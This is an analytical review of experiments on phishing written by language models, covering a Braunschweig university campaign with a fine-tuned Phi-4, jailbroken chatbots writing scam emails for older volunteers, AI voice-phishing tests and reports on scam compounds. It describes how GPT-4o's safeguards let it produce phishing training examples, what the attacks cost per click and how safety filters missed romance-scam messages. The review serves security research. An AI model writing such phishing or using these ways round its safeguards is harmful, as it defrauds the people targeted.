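- Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders. A fine-tuned copy of it then wrote the email, typically a conference invitation, a proposal to collaborate or a seminar announcement.

Processing all 4,010 people took about 50 hours, or 45 seconds each. The graphics card cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and faster Google searches cost another $20, for a total of about three cents per email. Heiding and colleagues had paid about four cents per email for closed models, so price would hardly affect an attacker's choice between open and closed models. The three-cent figure excludes fine-tuning and the time needed to build the software.

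Four kinds of email went out:

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by open-weight models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic phishing by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic phishing by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the models' spear phishing, which they calculate by dividing by the 3,310 emails they sent. For the other groups, they divide by the number of emails that arrived.

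A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human spear-phishing emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Only 99 of these emails arrived, so the true click rate could be from 16% to 33%, but even 16% is well above the models' rate. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, automated and expert emails both had a 54% click rate. Their experts had written a single email for everybody, while the Braunschweig researcher tailored each one. The weaker models in the Braunschweig experiment probably also account for some of the difference.

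The models' emails were still far cheaper, at about 30 cents per click. The researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which at a wage of $20 an hour comes to almost $10 per click. A criminal who wants access to any one account at a university would therefore use the models, but one who needs a particular person to click would do better to spend seven minutes writing the email.

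### Does personalisation almost triple the click rate?

According to the abstract, spear phishing by language models "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, and the paper gives the factor as 2.74. That number matches the ratio of the click rate for all the spear phishing (10.8%), including the 99 emails that a person wrote, to the rate for all the generic phishing (3.9%). Without the human-written emails, the ratio is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the lead researchers' institute, has "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text.

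All these ratios compare different kinds of people, because spear phishing went only to staff with public information about them, while most generic emails went to staff without any. The two groups respond differently. Among people without public information, 3.6% clicked on a generic email. Some may have stopped using their accounts, since 17% of the emails to this group never arrived.

Fortunately, Czybik and colleagues also picked 600 people with public information at random and sent them generic emails. Of these emails 547 arrived, and 32 people clicked, or 5.9%. The fair comparison is therefore

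(330 / 3,177) / (32 / 547) = 10.4% / 5.9% ≈ 1.8

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.25 to 2.5. The ratio is 1.9 if click rates are calculated from emails sent instead of emails delivered. Personalisation therefore very probably helped, but it did not nearly triple the click rate among comparable people. The university's own phishing exercises in 2024 suggest a similar effect. In those exercises, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on generic password emails, so the click rate for the models' spear phishing was between 1.5 and 2 times as high.

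The advantage also depended on how much the models had found out. Czybik and colleagues divided people with public information into three groups by the length of their profile:

| Profile | Spear phishing by models | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

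The experiment doesn't show that personalisation raised the click rate among people with long profiles. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of 4.5. Czybik and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of material paraphrases it, and so includes fewer concrete details in the email. But the typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other two groups, and that difference seems too small to halve the click rate. People with long profiles may include more professors, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and know to ignore them. Having little information online did not protect people in this experiment.

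Even the ratio of 1.8 may not be due to personalisation alone, because the emails also differed in what they offered. The human-written generic email asked people to reset a password for the university's file-sharing service, and resembled messages from earlier training. GPT-4o's generic email invited them to a survey about internal communication. Most spear-phishing emails offered an academic opportunity, which may be more tempting whether or not the email mentions the recipient's work. A generic conference invitation would have separated the effect of the offer from that of personalisation.

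### Warnings and spam filters

A week before the first phishing email, the university told its staff that an exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound because of this warning and because the models were modest. The warning probably reduced clicks, but it applied to the generic emails too, so it is less clear that it reduced the ratio of spear-phishing clicks to generic ones.

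The test also favoured the attacker because the university exempted the sending server from its spam filter, so the click rates apply only to emails that have already got through. Czybik and colleagues report that when the university's security systems did examine the 3,949 emails, they flagged only one. This is good evidence that the systems found little suspicious in the text. It is weaker evidence that a real campaign would get through, because filters can also react to an unfamiliar domain that suddenly writes to thousands of people. The researchers also note that the sender names recurred across many emails and would have been enough to block the campaign once somebody had spotted it.

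University addresses are also a convenient starting point. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, tested software that guesses people's names from their email addresses alone. The right name was among the guesses for 91% of internal addresses at Enron, a former energy company whose emails are public, but for only 56% of addresses from personal websites and blogs. Software that looks up private addresses would probably have less information to work with than the software in Braunschweig had.

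### GPT-4o's part in the open-weight emails

In early tests, small open-weight models often wrote badly structured or unsuitable emails. Czybik and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, a closed model, to generate fictitious profiles and matching phishing emails, and fine-tuned the local models on these examples. They used low-rank adaptation, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ten volunteers then rated sample emails without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers chose the fine-tuned Phi-4 based on these ratings.

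The experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with open-weight models alone, because the open model's training examples came from GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI's safeguards didn't prevent this. Anyone who can get such examples from GPT-4o could presumably also get the finished emails. Using the open model would still help a criminal in one way, because OpenAI's logs would contain only invented people and not the names of thousands of real targets.

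Nobody in the Braunschweig experiment received an email written by Phi-4 without fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning on clicks is unknown. The fine-tuning examples reflected GPT-4o's assessment of what makes a good phishing email, and none had been tested on recipients.

### The missing closed-model group

The Braunschweig experiment measured only one of the four ways in which openness could help an attacker, the cost of running the models, and it had no closed model for comparison. This was partly because sending thousands of employees' details to a company such as OpenAI would have been hard to reconcile with the university's privacy requirements, so the researchers kept all personal data on their own machines.

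They did try ChatGPT on a small group of people who had agreed to it, and found its profiles better than those of the local models. They didn't measure whether better profiles led to more clicks, but they regard poor profiles as the main weakness of their emails, so a closed model might well have achieved a click rate above 10%. In that case, an attacker who used a local model for secrecy would have got fewer clicks. But the local models were small, and an attacker with better hardware could run much stronger open-weight ones.

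Better models could exceed the human-written emails' 24.2%, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound. One researcher wrote those emails, with seven minutes for each, and a model could read more pages and write a better message.

The experiment had enough participants for a useful comparison of open and closed models, but it had no closed-model group. If the researchers had sent half of the 3,310 spear phishing recipients emails written by an open model and the other half emails written by a closed one, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and about 13%. This comparison would have been far more precise than any in Heiding and colleagues' experiments.

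Heiding and colleagues' result with closed models isn't directly comparable with the Braunschweig result, because their participants had volunteered to receive emails, while the Braunschweig staff had just read a warning about phishing. Maroni's thesis from Milan doesn't help much either. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, and found that personalised emails drew more clicks than a generic one, but only 28 students received each kind. Those in the personalised group had also signed up for the study through a form, whereas the others were part of a routine university exercise.

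### Emails to older people

One experiment sent people emails from both open-weight and closed models. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes the study, which was run with Reuters journalists and 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, and each received between one and three. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but about 4.5% of the emails. The 4.5% figure is the one to compare with click rates from studies that sent one email per person. The emails were not spear phishing, because they addressed older people in general, with offers such as a free coffee.

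| Chatbot | Weights of its models | Emails | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Open | 91 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 40 | 0 |
| Grok | Closed | 83 | 3 |
| Claude | Closed | 22 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Closed | 33 | 0 |

In total, emails written by the open-weight models got 8 clicks from 131 sent (6.1%), and those written by the closed models got 4 from 138 (2.9%). The difference is about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of the closed models to 8 in favour of the open ones. If emails from both kinds of model were equally likely to get a click, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

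All eight clicks for the open-weight models came from Meta AI. DeepSeek got none, but with only 40 emails, its true click rate could still be as high as 9%. Even that limit is too low, because it treats every email as a separate test. According to the Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), the journalists generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Each chatbot's result therefore depends on very few messages and on the journalists' judgment. The journalists say the study was not meant to compare the chatbots.

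The team used Meta AI and DeepSeek as hosted chatbots and did not download the weights. The experiment therefore compares the writing of several companies' models but does not test what an attacker gains from having the weights, and a larger sample would not have changed that. In separate tests, Heiding and Lermen found that models varied widely in how readily they wrote such emails, and that the most compliant included both open and closed models.

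### Scam calls

In a later study of phone calls rather than emails, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 American adults to listen to a scam call or read a transcript of one. About 16.5% said they would or might do what the caller wanted. The share was 36% when the caller used a cloned voice to pose as a sister in distress. The question was hypothetical, and people may respond differently to a real call.

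The study covered six voice systems, including ones from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but did not compare open with closed ones. The study's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that three of the six would earn a scammer a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, while Meta's and OpenAI's would lose money. The researchers divided participants among 37 combinations of scenario and voice, with about 110 people in each, so a result of 16.5% for one combination would be uncertain by about 7 points either way. Small differences between voices would be hard to detect, even if someone later grouped the voices by openness.

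### Which models criminals use

Criminals' choice of models could show whether they find open-weight models more useful, but there is little evidence about it. Reuters spoke to three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal companies run large-scale online fraud. All three said they had routinely used ChatGPT, a closed service, to translate, play roles and compose replies to victims. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called it the AI tool that scammers use most. Three people are too few to represent the whole industry, and Okindo left his compound in April 2025, when open-weight models were weaker than they are now.

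For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed a much larger group of 145 insiders, mostly trafficked workers, between 2022 and 2025. The interviews covered scams in which the fraudster befriends or courts a victim for weeks before proposing a fake investment. The researchers concluded that the organisations running these scams already use language models widely. They also ran conversations of this kind through three common safety filters, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, which flagged none of them. The messages consist of friendly questions and sympathy, so each is harmless on its own. A company that checks only the text passing through its closed model would therefore miss such a scam.

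Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned people who used Claude for phishing, and OpenAI said that its investigators cut off violators. Such reports overrepresent company-run services, because nobody can count the criminals who run a model at home. A lack of reported phishing with private open-weight models is therefore consistent with criminals using them rarely or all the time.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Their customers can stay anonymous and switch to another account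 after a ban, so they get some of the benefits of an open-weight model without needing the hardware to run one. The agency was describing automated break-ins rather than phishing emails, and Martin's report doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.
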